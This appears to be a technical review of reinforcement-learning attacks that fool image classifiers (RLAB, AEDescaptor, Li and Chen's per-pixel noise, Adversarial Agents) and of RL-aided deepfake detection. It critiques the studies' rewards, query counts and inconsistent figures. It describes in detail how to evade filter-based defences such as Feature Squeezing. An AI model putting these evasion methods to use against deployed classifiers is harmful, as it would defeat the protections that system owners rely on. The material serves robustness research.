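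Sarkar and his colleagues at Hewlett Packard Enterprise apply small squares of noise or blur to images. They have published several versions of their attack, RLAB, starting with *Measuring Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack Using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, 2022). The early versions add only Gaussian noise. The 2025 version also offers brightness shifts, blur and dead pixels, and users can add their own filters.

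### How RLAB alters an image

RLAB divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 12,544 patches of two by two pixels. Each step works as follows:

1. RLAB applies the filter to each patch separately and measures how much the probability of the correct class falls. It ranks the patches with the largest effect first.
2. It measures the effect of restoring the patches that earlier steps distorted, and ranks first those whose distortion contributes least.
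3. The agent receives both lists, the class probabilities and the L2 distances after the last four steps.
4. The agent chooses how many patches to distort and how many to restore.
5. RLAB distorts and restores that many patches, starting from the top of each list.

The process repeats until the classifier makes a mistake or the attack reaches its limit of 3,500.

In the 2023 versions, the agent picks a number $N$ from 1 to 8, and RLAB distorts $N+1$ patches and restores $N$, so the L2 distance grows by about as much as if it had distorted a single patch. In the 2025 version, the agent picks the two numbers separately. It can distort up to eight patches and must restore fewer than it distorts, which leaves at most 36 possible actions.

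The agent controls only a small part of the attack, because the rankings determine where to distort and Sarkar and colleagues set each filter's strength by hand in advance. With a single filter, the agent learns only how many patches to alter.

It does so with a dueling deep Q-network, a version of the deep Q-network that splits its last layer into two parts. One part estimates the value $V(s)$ of the current state, and the other estimates the advantage $A(s,a)$ of each action. The usual way to combine them, with $k$ possible actions, is

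$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{a'} A(s,a').$$

This design helps when the choice of action often makes little difference, because the network can learn how promising a state is without learning each action's value from scratch. That is probably common in RLAB, where the agent may be choosing whether to distort four patches or five.

Restoring patches lets the attack correct earlier choices. Sarkar and colleagues contrast this with board games, in which a program looks several moves ahead because it can't take a move back, and argue that RLAB can skip the look-ahead. The work per step then grows in proportion to the number of patches $n$, whereas a full search $d$ moves deep would grow as $n^d$. The results may be worse, however, because RLAB tests patches one at a time and can miss combinations. For example, two patches that each lower the probability by 0.001 on their own but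 by 0.1 together will both rank low.

Once the classifier first mislabels the image, a clean-up stage removes unnecessary distortion. It repeatedly restores the patch that gives the largest reduction in L2 distance relative to the change in the classifier's probabilities, as long as the classifier stays wrong.

### Choosing among several filters

When several filters are available, the agent picks one for the current step and then the numbers of patches. Sarkar and colleagues set the filters' strengths so that each adds about the same distance. Over several steps, the attack might brighten a patch and later blur it, so each patch can receive its own short pipeline in an order the agent has learned to choose.

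There is little evidence on agents that choose both the filters and where to apply them. Sarkar and colleagues show an image altered by a mixture of filters in 176 steps, with a final L2 distance of 4.45, but their results tables cover only single filters. Without averages for mixtures, we can't tell whether giving the agent a choice of filters helps.

Neither RLAB nor PatchAttack trains an agent to set the strength of each operation in an ordered whole-image pipeline.

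### The reward

RLAB's reward is the change in a quantity called probability dilution (PD), divided by the change in L2 distance. With $p_g$ the probability of the correct class and $p_k$ the probabilities of its strongest rivals,

$$PD = -\frac{1}{\ln(1/p_g)} + \sum_k \frac{1}{\ln(1/p_k)}, \qquad r = \frac{\Delta PD}{\Delta L_2}.$$

For example, with one rival class, a step might lower the correct class's score from 0.9 to 0.6, raise the rival's from 0.05 to 0.3 and add 0.5 to the L2 distance.

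| Term | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | −9.49 | −1.96 | +7.53 |
| Rival class | 0.33 | 0.83 | +0.50 |
| PD | −9.16 | −1.13 | +8.03 |

The reward is $8.03/0.5 \approx 16$. Using logarithms to another base would multiply every reward by the same constant.

Nearly all of this reward comes from the term for the correct class, because that term changes steeply when the classifier is confident. Lowering $p_g$ from 0.99 to 0.90 raises PD by 90, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.3 raises PD by only 1.1. The steps that first lower a confident classifier's confidence therefore earn far more than the later steps that change its answer.

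Dividing by the distance also means that the agent can earn more by taking more steps, although Sarkar and colleagues want it to take few. If the attack made the same change in two equal steps, each would have half the gain and half the distance, so each would earn 16. With the discount of 0.95, the total would be about 31, nearly double the reward for a single step.

The ratio is also unstable when a step barely changes the distance. If the step above had added 0.05 instead of 0.5, its reward would have been 160. If restoring heavily distorted patches had reduced the distance, the reward would have been negative even though the attack had improved on both measures. RLAB makes this less likely by always distorting more patches than it restores, but the formula does not prevent it. PatchAttack avoids the problem because it subtracts an area penalty instead of dividing by one.

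### Results with four filters

Sarkar and colleagues tested each filter on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They trained the agent on 80% of ImageNet's validation images and took the test images from the remaining 20%. The success rate was 100% with every filter.

| Filter | Fixed strength | Average queries | Average L2 | Largest L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | variance 0.005 | 166 | 2.48 | 4.74 |
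| Brightness | shift of −0.1 | 266 | 3.93 | 6.94 |
| Gaussian blur | standard deviation 1 | 201 | 5.33 | 9.30 |
| Dead pixels | half the pixels in a patch | 75 | 13.58 | 21.16 |

Dead pixels fool the network in the fewest queries, but they change the image more than five times as much as noise does. Only noise stays within the usual L2 limit of 5 on every image. RLAB has no built-in limit of this kind and keeps adding distortion until the classifier makes a mistake or the budget runs out. Its 100% success rate with the other three filters is therefore not comparable with the rates of attacks that must stay within an L2 distance of 5.

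Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The average for noise is 166 queries in the comparison of filters but 178 in the paper's other tables. A distance of 6.94 for brightness is listed as the maximum in one table and as the average in another. The paper also reports that the noise filter changes no colour value by more than 0.07. Noise with a variance of 0.005 has a standard deviation of about 0.071, so roughly a third of the altered values should change by more than 0.071, unless the program limits the noise.

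The attack also succeeded on every image with other networks and datasets. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues report in *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* that, with Gaussian noise, it took an average of 132 queries for Inception-V3, 98 for VGG-16 and 60 for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. A targeted attack on Inception-V3 took 180 queries in the 2025 version. All three networks are convolutional designs from 2014 and 2015.

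Sarkar reports improvements over the Square attack of 42%, 32% and 31% for ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and VGG-16, and the 2023 papers repeat these figures. But the tables in the 2023 papers imply 58%, 62% and 31% fewer queries. Both sets of figures depend on what counts as a query in RLAB.

### Filter strength and patch size

Because the strengths are fixed, Sarkar and colleagues compared several values by running the attack on 1,000 images with each.

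| Filter | Strength | Average queries | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (variance) | 0.0005 | 981 | 4.42 |
| | 0.001 | 621 | 5.31 |
| | 0.005 | 178 | 2.48 |
| | 0.01 | 123 | 6.24 |
| Blur (standard deviation) | 1 | 201 | 5.33 |
| | 2 | 134 | 9.63 |
| Brightness (shift) | −0.1 | 266 | 6.94 |
| | 0.1 | 241 | 7.21 |
| | −0.5 | 82 | 8.51 |
| | 0.5 | 90 | 8.97 |

Stronger filters need fewer queries but usually change the image more. For example, doubling the blur cuts the queries by a third and raises the average distance by 81%. RLAB's agent has to use the same strength throughout. An agent that could choose the strength at each step might begin with strong distortion and finish with small adjustments.

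The noise variance of 0.005 looks like an exception, with both few queries and the smallest distance, but part of that advantage comes from mixing results from different versions of the attack. Between the 2023 and 2025 versions of this table, Sarkar and colleagues updated only the row for 0.005, their chosen setting. Its distance was 4.01 in the 2023 version, 9% below that of the next-best variance, and is 44% below in the 2025 version. They don't explain why the distance fell.

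The comparison of patch sizes has the same flaw. In the 2023 version, the average distance for two-by-two patches is 4.03, and the figures for the larger patches are the same as in the 2025 version. The success rate is again 100% throughout.

| Patch size | Patches in the image | Average queries | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12,544 | 178 | 2.48 |
| 4 × 4 | 3,136 | 197 | 11.29 |
| 8 × 8 | 784 | 188 | 17.52 |
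| 16 × 16 | 196 | 133 | 32.16 |
| 32 × 32 | 49 | 114 | 63.45 |

Even with the older figure, small patches give a much smaller L2 distance than large ones. A large patch covers many pixels that hardly affect the classifier, and the attack distorts them all. At the largest size, the attack adds several layers of noise, since one layer over the whole picture would give a distance of about 27 and the average is 63.

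### What the agent contributes

In 2023, Sarkar and colleagues compared the learned policy with a simple rule that used the same sensitivity lists but altered a fixed, pre-tuned number of patches at each step. On ResNet-50, the rule needed an average of 210 queries and reached an L2 distance of 5.62. The trained agent needed 169 queries (20% fewer) and reached a distance of 4.03 (28% smaller).

The agent therefore improved the attack, but most of the attack's effectiveness comes from the ranking of patches. Sarkar and colleagues don't report the fixed rule's success rate or the variation between training runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The test also covers only noise. Choosing among filters is a more complex decision, and a fixed rule might do worse at it.

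### Counting the queries

RLAB's main claimed advantage is its low query count, but that count appears to leave out most of the images the classifier has to process. Ranking the patches requires measuring how distorting each one changes the probability of the correct class, which takes a separate query for each patch in a black-box attack. Distorting all the patches at once would return a single set of probabilities, which wouldn't show the effect of any one patch.

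Ranking all 12,544 patches therefore takes 12,544 queries, before RLAB tests which patches to restore. That is 3.6 times the budget of 3,500 queries and about 70 times the reported average of 178. The same problem arises on CIFAR-10, where an image has 256 patches but the reported average is 60 queries.

No version from 2023 onwards defines a query, but several details suggest that Sarkar and colleagues count one per step:

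- They use the words interchangeably. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, in *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness*, write "steps (queries)".
- The budget of 3,500 queries equals the maximum number of passes through the main loop of the published pseudo-code.
- The 2025 version describes the whole sensitivity analysis as an inexpensive query, because a graphics processor can run it in parallel.
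- The reported number hardly depends on the number of patches. Moving from the smallest patches to the largest makes a ranking 256 times cheaper, but the average falls only from 178 to 114.

The 178 queries therefore almost certainly exclude the separate evaluations, though Sarkar and colleagues don't say so. If the attack ranks every patch at each of 178 steps, it needs about 2.2 million queries per image just to choose where to add distortion, whereas the Square attack averages 401 queries.

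The total might be lower, because the pseudo-code calculates the sensitivities once, before the loop begins. The text describes recalculating them at every step, and the agent's state depends on this. But even a single ranking followed by 178 steps would take 12,722 queries, more than the 10,000-query limit that Sarkar and colleagues give for the competing attacks. The clean-up stage adds more queries, and it is unclear from the papers whether the average includes them.

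This matters less to developers who test their own classifier, since they can run many evaluations in parallel. Sarkar and colleagues process 128 images at a time on eight graphics processors, so ranking the patches of one image once would fill 98 batches. An attacker who pays for each query to a remote service would spend far more on RLAB than its published averages suggest.

### Test sets built with the attack

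RLAB can also produce test sets for other classifiers, in the style of ImageNet-C. To do this, the attack continues past the first mistake until the image reaches a chosen L2 distance. Sarkar and colleagues made versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with noise and blur at five strengths. They then tested models that ranked highly for resistance to common distortions on RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

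On CIFAR-10, the researchers kept sets whose average distance was within 25% of that of the matching set in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. The models were usually less accurate on RLAB's images than on the standard ones. On ImageNet, RLAB's images also lowered accuracy more while changing the pictures less. At the highest strength, the average L2 distance was 58.8 for noise and 25.6 for blur, compared with 99.3 and 79.8 in ImageNet-C.

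These results support choosing locations more strongly than the query counts do. ImageNet-C spreads noise and blur over the whole picture, while RLAB concentrates them where they impair the classifier's performance. The comparison used the same original images for both sets, so differences in image difficulty can't explain the results.

The distorted images also transfer to other networks. Sarkar and colleagues made CIFAR-10 images to fool ResNet-50, Inception-V3 or VGG-16 and tested each set on the other two networks, whose accuracy was between 9% and 20%. An attack that stops at the first mistake would probably transfer less well. Sarkar and colleagues average these results over noise and blur, so it's unclear which of the two transfers better.

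### Retraining on RLAB's images

A developer can add adversarial images to the training data to make a classifier more robust. Sarkar and colleagues trained networks for five more epochs (passes through the data) with RLAB's images, then tested them on CIFAR-10-C. They compared the results with those from three other ways of altering training images. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and AugMix applies varied combinations of image operations.

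The table gives the degradation error in percentage points, which is the average error on distorted images minus the error on clean ones.

| Network | Mixup | CutMix | AugMix | RLAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.0 | 31.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| DenseNet | 24.0 | 33.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 |
| Inception-V3 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Average | 27.3 | 29.3 | 13.1 | 8.8 |

RLAB has the lowest degradation for all three networks, but this doesn't show that its networks classify distorted images best. Suppose one network has an error of 5% on clean images and 18% on distorted ones, and another has 20% and 26%. The second degrades by only 6 points, compared with 13 for the first, but makes more mistakes on both sets. Sarkar and colleagues don't report the clean errors, so a reader can't rule out a similar pattern in their results.

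All the methods used the same random seed, and the table gives no variation between runs. It also averages over all 15 distortions, including Gaussian noise, so training on noisy patches may have helped mainly with noise and left the network weak against other distortions such as fog. Retraining for the same five epochs on images with randomly placed noise would be a useful control. Without it, the benefit of the agent's choices can't be separated from the benefit of seeing noisy images at all.

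Sarkar and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on images from one attack and tested it against others. The attacks included Square, which changes randomly placed squares, and SimBA, which adds or subtracts randomly drawn patterns one at a time. The table gives the error on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Tested against | Retrained on SimBA | Retrained on Square | Retrained on RLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | not given | 99.8 | 7.8 |
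| Square | 55.8 | not given | 51.6 |
| RLAB | 88.6 | 97.8 | not given |

Training on RLAB's images gave the network strong protection against SimBA. It gave little more protection against Square than training on SimBA's images did, and Square still fooled the network on about half the images. The table does not include how well each network resisted the attack it had trained on. In a separate comparison, RLAB needed more steps and more distortion to fool the retrained networks than the original ones.

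The near-total failure of Square training against SimBA may be specific to this setting. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the error for the same combination was only 2.15%, compared with 1.37% after training on RLAB's images. Sarkar and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Agents that help detect deepfakes

*On Improving Cross-dataset Generalization of Deepfake Detectors* (Nadimpalli and Rattani, 2022) uses the same methods to make a detector of manipulated faces more accurate. The agent receives the features that the detector computes from an image and chooses from 14 options, including rotation, brightness, contrast and leaving the image unchanged. For each new image, the system applies the agent's three highest-rated options separately and averages the detector's three scores.

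The reward is meant to be the fall in the detector's loss, the opposite of an attacker's reward. The printed equation makes the reward positive even when the loss rises, which contradicts the accompanying text and is probably an error.

Nadimpalli and Rattani trained four detectors on the FaceForensics++ dataset and tested them on that dataset and two others. They used two kinds of agent: a deep Q-network and an agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The table shows results averaged over the four detectors. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine image, so guessing would score 0.5.

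| Operations applied at test time | FaceForensics++ | DeeperForensics-1.0 | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.906 | 0.633 |
| Three at random | 0.935 | 0.874 | 0.600 |
| Three chosen by a deep Q-network | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.629 |
| Three chosen by PPO | 0.967 | 0.916 | 0.641 |

PPO's choices beat random ones by about 0.04 on the two new datasets, but most of this difference comes from avoiding the harm that random operations do to the detectors. PPO gains only 0.010 on DeeperForensics-1.0 and 0.008 on Celeb-DF over leaving the images alone. Nadimpalli and Rattani report gains of 0.021 and 0.018, which don't match the averages of their results. The deep Q-network did slightly worse than no processing.

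The number of operations also matters. With the best detector, AUC on Celeb-DF was 0.665 with one operation, 0.669 with three and 0.605 with five. Nadimpalli and Rattani chose three after comparing results on the same datasets they used for evaluation, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

An agent can also choose how to alter the training images. *Improving Deepfake Detection with Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Data Augmentation* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to AutoAugment, a Google Brain system that used reinforcement learning to find image alterations that improve a classifier's accuracy. The paper's agent, trained with PPO, chooses among seven ways of creating fake faces. Four are face-manipulation methods from FaceForensics++, and the others blend images or alter their frequencies. None is an ordinary filter such as blur or noise.

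The reward has four parts:

- how close the detector's outputs are to the correct answers on its training images;
- how much its AUC has improved on a validation set;
- how likely it is to misclassify the altered faces;
- a penalty for changing the policy too quickly.

The first part has the largest weight at the start, and the weights change during training so that the detector learns easy fakes before difficult ones. The third part makes the agent an attacker, but the detector trains on the fakes that the agent selects, so a successful attack gives the detector a training example that it currently gets wrong. In RLAB's simpler retraining experiments, the attack first produces images and the classifier then trains on them.

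Zhou and colleagues trained their detector on FaceForensics++ and tested it on five other datasets. Its average AUC was 0.850, compared with 0.831 for the best earlier method, which makes fakes in only one way. The result depended on the detector's network. The new method improved AUC by 0.020 with EfficientNet-B4 and by 0.010 with a Swin Transformer, but with ResNet-50 it did worse than the earlier method, at 0.791 against 0.809.

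They also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributes. One part is a training penalty that discourages the detector from relying on traces peculiar to one kind of fake. With this penalty and the easy-to-hard schedule, but without the agent's augmentations, AUC on the second version of Celeb-DF was 0.810. Adding them raised it to 0.854. Expanding the set of forgery methods beyond the original seven didn't help. Average AUC was 0.849 with the larger set and 0.850 with the original.

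The main experiments don't include an agent that picks among the seven methods at random, so some of the gain may come from showing the detector several kinds of fake, regardless of how the system chooses them.

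## Experiments in which a policy sets the pixels themselves

A defender can use image filters too, applying them to every incoming picture to remove adversarial patterns before the classifier runs. The attacker then has to make pixel changes that still fool the classifier after filtering. In *Escaping Filter-based Adversarial Example Defense*, Dan, Lei and colleagues (2022) present AEDescaptor, a policy-gradient attack for this situation. It needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its weights. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits.

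### Filters in series and in parallel

Both attacked defences use a median filter and a bit-depth filter, which rounds every grey value to one of a few levels. In the series defence, the image passes through one filter and then the other before it reaches the classifier. The filters remove pixels that differ from their neighbours, and the classifier often recovers the right answer.

The parallel defence is Feature Squeezing, which Baia and colleagues' colour filters also had to evade. If $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ are the class probabilities for the unfiltered, the median-filtered and the bit-depth-reduced image, the largest disagreement between any two is

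$$D_{\max} = \max_{i\neq j} \|Y_i - Y_j\|_1,$$

and the defence flags the image if it exceeds 0.3076. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences.

AEDescaptor starts from a randomly initialised neural network and repeats these steps for one image:

1. The network reads the original image and outputs a probability for each of its 784 pixels.
2. The program flips each pixel with that probability and otherwise leaves it alone. Flipping replaces a grey value $x$ with $1-x$, so black becomes white.
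3. The altered image goes through the filters and the classifier.
4. The program calculates a reward from the class probabilities and updates the network.

Every round starts from the original image, so each episode is a single step. Allowing only two options per pixel cuts the number of possible images from about $10^{1888}$ to about $10^{236}$, which Dan and colleagues say speeds up training considerably.

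For the series defence, the reward is

$$r = y_{\text{target}} - y_{\text{true}} - \beta\,\|a\|_0,$$

where $y_{\text{target}}$ and $y_{\text{true}}$ are the probabilities of the class the attacker wants and of the correct class, and $\|a\|_0$ is the number of flipped pixels. The constant $\beta$ is the price of a flip.

For the parallel defence, the attacker wants all three predictions to agree on the wrong class. The reward therefore subtracts the distance of each prediction from the desired one, $Y_{\text{target}}$:

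$$r = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} \|Y_i - Y_{\text{target}}\|_1 - \delta\,\|a\|_0 .$$

The formula does not need a term for $D_{\max}$. If every prediction is within 0.15 of the target, any two predictions differ by at most 0.30, which is below the threshold.

### The price of a flip

In the series reward, the difference between the two probabilities ranges from −1, when the classifier assigns probability 1 to the correct class, to +1, when it assigns probability 1 to the target. The attack can therefore raise this difference by at most 2, however many pixels it flips. At $\beta = 0.01$, an image with more than 200 flips scores worse than the original, even if it fools the classifier completely. At $\beta = 0.08$, the limit is 25 flips, about 3% of the image.

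Dan and colleagues tried nine values of $\beta$ on a picture of a 2 that they wanted the classifier to label as a 3. With $\beta = 0$ the attack altered many pixels, and higher values kept the image closer to the original. They write that the changes disappear and the attack fails when $\beta$ is above 0.08. The predictions printed with the images suggest that it had already failed at 0.08, where the label was again 2. At 0.04 the label appears to be 8, which is neither the correct digit nor the target.

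The median filter makes single flips almost useless. In a black area, a 3×3 window has a white median only if at least five of its nine pixels are white, and a 5×5 window needs 13 of 25. Flipping one pixel there incurs the penalty $\beta$ and changes nothing after filtering. The agent has to find groups of flips that work together, which are easier for a person to see. The bit-depth filter is less of an obstacle, because a pixel flipped from black to white is already at one of the permitted levels.

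### Complete success on 24 digits

Dan and colleagues chose six digit changes, three they considered easy (2 to 3, 5 to 6 and 8 to 9) and three they considered hard (1 to 0, 4 to 6 and 6 to 7). They attacked each with two median windows and two bit depths. The published rates are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which fits one attack per combination against each defence. AEDescaptor succeeded every time against both defences.

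The images are much less impressive than the success rate. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that only the change from 2 to 3 is hard to notice, and that the other five cases show relatively large modifications that people might detect. They argue that checking large collections by eye is usually impractical. This is a fair point about automated systems, but people should still be able to recognise an adversarial example, and the study did not test whether they still read the altered digits correctly.

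Whole-pixel inversion also suits MNIST unusually well, because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Inverting a pixel in a photograph barely changes it if it is mid-grey, but leaves an obvious speck if it is dark or bright.

The images transferred less well to deeper classifiers. The share that also fooled another network was 66.67% for both LeNet (seven layers) and AlexNet (eight layers), and about 17% to 21% for VGGNet (16 layers). These figures need checking because the detailed results for the three hard cases are identical to those for the three easy cases, including a confidence of 2.12% for LeNet. At least one set is probably a copying error.

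An attacker who knows the classifier can use gradients against a median filter, which has an ordinary derivative, and can handle the rounding with approximation methods such as BPDA. Dan and colleagues therefore overstate the case for reinforcement learning when they argue that a non-differentiable filter interrupts the gradient and makes gradient attacks infeasible. A better reason for AEDescaptor's design is that the attacker doesn't know the classifier. That makes other black-box attacks the relevant comparison, but the paper doesn't include any or report how many queries AEDescaptor uses.

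### An update that averages where it should multiply

A policy gradient needs the probability of the whole action, which here is a decision for all 784 pixels. If the program decides each pixel independently, that probability is the product of the individual ones, and its logarithm is a sum of logarithms. Dan and colleagues instead define it as the average,

$$\pi = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j} p_{ij},$$

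where $m$ and $n$ are the height and width of the image and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of the decision the program made for that pixel.

The difference matters. Take one pixel with flip probability $\gamma$, and let the average reward be $r_1$ when the program flips it and $r_0$ when it doesn't. With respect to the pixel's logit, the correct gradient is $\gamma(1-\gamma)(r_1 - r_0)$, which is positive whenever flipping pays better. The averaged version gives approximately

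$$\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{S}\,\big[\gamma r_1 - (1-\gamma) r_0\big],$$

with $S$ the sum of all the $p_{ij}$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.1$, $r_1 = 0.8$ and $r_0 = 0.4$. The correct gradient is $+0.036$, but the bracket in the averaged version is $0.08 - 0.36 = -0.28$, so the program would make flipping rarer even though it earns twice as much.

The averaged formula favours whichever decision is already more likely when rewards are positive, and pushes every probability towards one half when they are negative. An untrained network flips roughly half the pixels, or 392, which incurs a penalty of 3.92 at $\beta = 0.01$ and makes every reward negative. A program that followed the formula would therefore tend to keep flipping about half the pixels. The published examples have far fewer changes at high $\beta$, so the actual program probably does something else, such as averaging the logarithms, which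 would give the correct direction and only shrink the step.

Li, Dan and colleagues (2024) later extended the attack, under the name URL2AED, in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Escape Automatic Filter-based Adversarial Example Defense*. They designed separate rewards for targeted and untargeted attacks and tested them on three public datasets instead of one. They varied the penalty for a change and the filter settings, and measured running time and transfer to other networks. They report high success rates and good transfer. The new title limits the claim to automatic defences, which fits the earlier images, where the changes were visible.

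### A noise distribution for every pixel

Li and Chen's attack from 2020 also learns a separate distribution for each pixel, but it makes small changes and works on ImageNet photographs. In its standard form, each pixel can stay the same or become brighter or darker by 0.05, with the same change in all three colour channels. With three options for each of 224 by 224 pixels, the attack has 150,528 parameters to learn.

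The loss, which the attack minimises, is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; f_y - \max_{k\neq y} f_k\big) + \lambda\, d(x, x+\delta),$$

where $f_y$ is the classifier's score for the correct class, $f_k$ is its score for another class and $\delta$ is the noise. The first term reaches zero when the prediction changes. The distance $d$ is usually $1-\text{SSIM}$. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Start with no noise and give the three options equal probabilities at every pixel.
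2. Draw noise for the whole image from the current probabilities.
3. Take the best noise found so far and replace a square covering 1% of the image with the new draw.
4. Query the classifier and compute the loss.
5. Adjust the probabilities according to how the loss compares with the best one so far.
6. Stop if the prediction has changed, and otherwise return to step 2.

Replacing only about 500 pixels at a time keeps successive images similar, so a change in the loss gives information about the effect of those pixels. Because the baseline is the best loss so far, most draws count as failures, and the policy learns mainly which noise values to avoid.

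Li and Chen attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 images with a limit of 10,000 queries and varied the weight $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Success (%) | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 356 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.076 | 0.081 | 401 |
| 100 | 97.4 | 0.036 | 0.051 | 1,395 |
| 200 | 92.2 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 2,534 |
| Searched for each image | 100 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 7,678 |

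A small penalty of $\lambda = 10$ reduces the structural change by a sixth and needs only 45 extra queries. The number of queries rises quickly as $\lambda$ increases further. Searching for a suitable $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,000 for every image gives by far the least distortion, but uses about 19 times as many queries as fixing $\lambda$ at 10.

The choice of penalty had little effect on $1-\text{SSIM}$. With $\lambda = 10$, penalising the number of changed pixels, as AEDescaptor does, gave a value of 0.077, almost the same as penalising $1-\text{SSIM}$ directly. It took 536 queries instead of 401 and changed 13.3% of the pixels. The shape of the distribution had a larger effect. When Li and Chen replaced the free choice among three values with a normal distribution, $1-\text{SSIM}$ rose from 0.076 to 0.118 and the colour difference became eight times as large.

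They also compared the method with other black-box attacks, adding the same SSIM penalty ($\lambda = 10$) to each. These are the results for ResNet-50. Bandits is the attack by Ilyas and colleagues that uses prior knowledge about gradients.

| Attack | Success (%) | 1 − SSIM | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 100 | 0.268 | 65 |
| Bandits | 89.3 | 0.303 | 1,020 |
| Li and Chen | 100 | 0.076 | 401 |

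Li and Chen's images are much closer to the originals, while Square needs only a sixth of the queries. Most of the difference in distortion remains without the penalty, when Li and Chen's attack scores 0.091 and Square scores 0.279. Square covers the picture with stripes at full strength, whereas Li and Chen start from a clean image, add noise one square at a time and stop at the classifier's first mistake. They did not run their attack with the probabilities frozen at their starting values, so the contribution of the learned policy is unknown. Drawing noise at random and keeping the best result might achieve much of the same effect.

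Ten people each compared 100 pairs of adversarial images and judged which image in each pair was less distorted. One image came from the version of Li and Chen's attack that searches for $\lambda$, and the other came from a competing attack. The participants chose Li and Chen's image 82.1% of the time and saw no difference 10.0% of the time. The result applies to this version, which needs more than 7,000 queries, and most of the competing attacks made no comparable effort to reduce distortion.

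Li and Chen also tested the method when it could change only pixels outside a box around the object. It still fooled ResNet-50 on 93.8% of images, with an average of 3,775 queries and a limit of 40,000. They then attacked an Inception-V3 network trained to resist adversarial examples, using a slightly looser limit of 0.0625 on the change to each colour value. Its accuracy fell from 73.4% to 1.8%, while an ordinary version's fell from 75.8% to 0.8%. The defence offered very little protection, though the successful images were slightly more distorted.

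Li and Chen also prove that the method converges. For a non-convex loss, they show that the gradient of the average loss eventually approaches zero, but the proof does not establish how many steps this takes. The search can meet this condition and still settle on noise that leaves the prediction unchanged, so the proof does not guarantee that an attack will succeed.

### An agent that gains experience across images

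Li and Chen's attack and AEDescaptor both start learning afresh on each new image. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one policy on many images and then applies it to others. The agent receives the current image, its correct label and the classifier's output. At each step, which takes one query, it picks five of the image's colour values and changes each by at most 0.05. The agent learns by PPO, an actor-critic method that limits how much the policy changes at each update.

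Domico and colleagues built two versions, which match the two forms of the attacker's problem. RL Max Loss has a hard limit of 0.3 on the L2 distance. With $Z_y$ the classifier's confidence in the correct class, it tracks the margin

$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; Z_y(x) - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i(x)\big),$$

and its reward is the fall in $m$. If a change doesn't lower the margin, the program undoes it. RL Min Norm has no limit on distance. Its reward is the fall in the margin minus a weight $c$ times the increase in L2 distance, and the program keeps a change only if this reward is positive.

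The limit of 0.3 is strict, and the success rates are correspondingly low. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, the attacker can change 36 of them by 0.05 each, or all of them by about 0.005, which is little more than one level out of 255.

Domico and colleagues trained agents against each of three classifiers, a ResNet-50, a VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. Over 1,200 policy updates, the success rate of RL Max Loss rose by 13.2% on VGG-16, 9.3% on ResNet-50 and 8.7% on ViT-B/16. The average number of queries for a successful attack fell by up to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and up to 16.9% on SVHN. RL Min Norm improved less. Its success rate rose by between 5.1% and 9.7%, and it used fewer queries only against VGG-16, where the number fell by 6.6%.

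An early version of the paper reported larger gains on a single ResNet-50, with 19.4% more success and 53.2% fewer queries. That experiment used smaller steps, each changing three colour values by at most 0.01, and a looser limit of 0.5.

These gains are real but modest, and an untrained agent already does well. RL Max Loss ended at 64% and 59% on the two sets of training images for VGG-16, so it must have started at about half. Before training, the agent's choices are close to random, so most of the attack's success comes from the rule that undoes every unhelpful change, much as it comes from the ranking of patches in RLAB.

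The next table gives results on images the agents had not trained on. Success is in per cent, and query counts are averages over successful attacks. The L2 distance was 0.30 for both RL Max Loss and Square.

| Dataset and classifier | Max Loss: success | Max Loss: queries | Min Norm: success | Min Norm: queries | Min Norm: L2 | Square: success | Square: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
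| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59 | 315 | 62 | 155 | 0.35 | 53 | 335 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64 | 259 | 55 | 103 | 0.29 | 61 | 350 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28 | 332 | 17 | 148 | 0.12 | 31 | 344 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45 | 285 | 53 | 249 | 0.36 | 48 | 263 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60 | 255 | 65 | 186 | 0.42 | 48 | 273 |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32 | 344 | 18 | 192 | 0.18 | 29 | 262 |

RL Max Loss succeeded on between 30% and 64% of the training images. The policies work about as well on new images, so they have learned something general about each classifier instead of memorising pictures.

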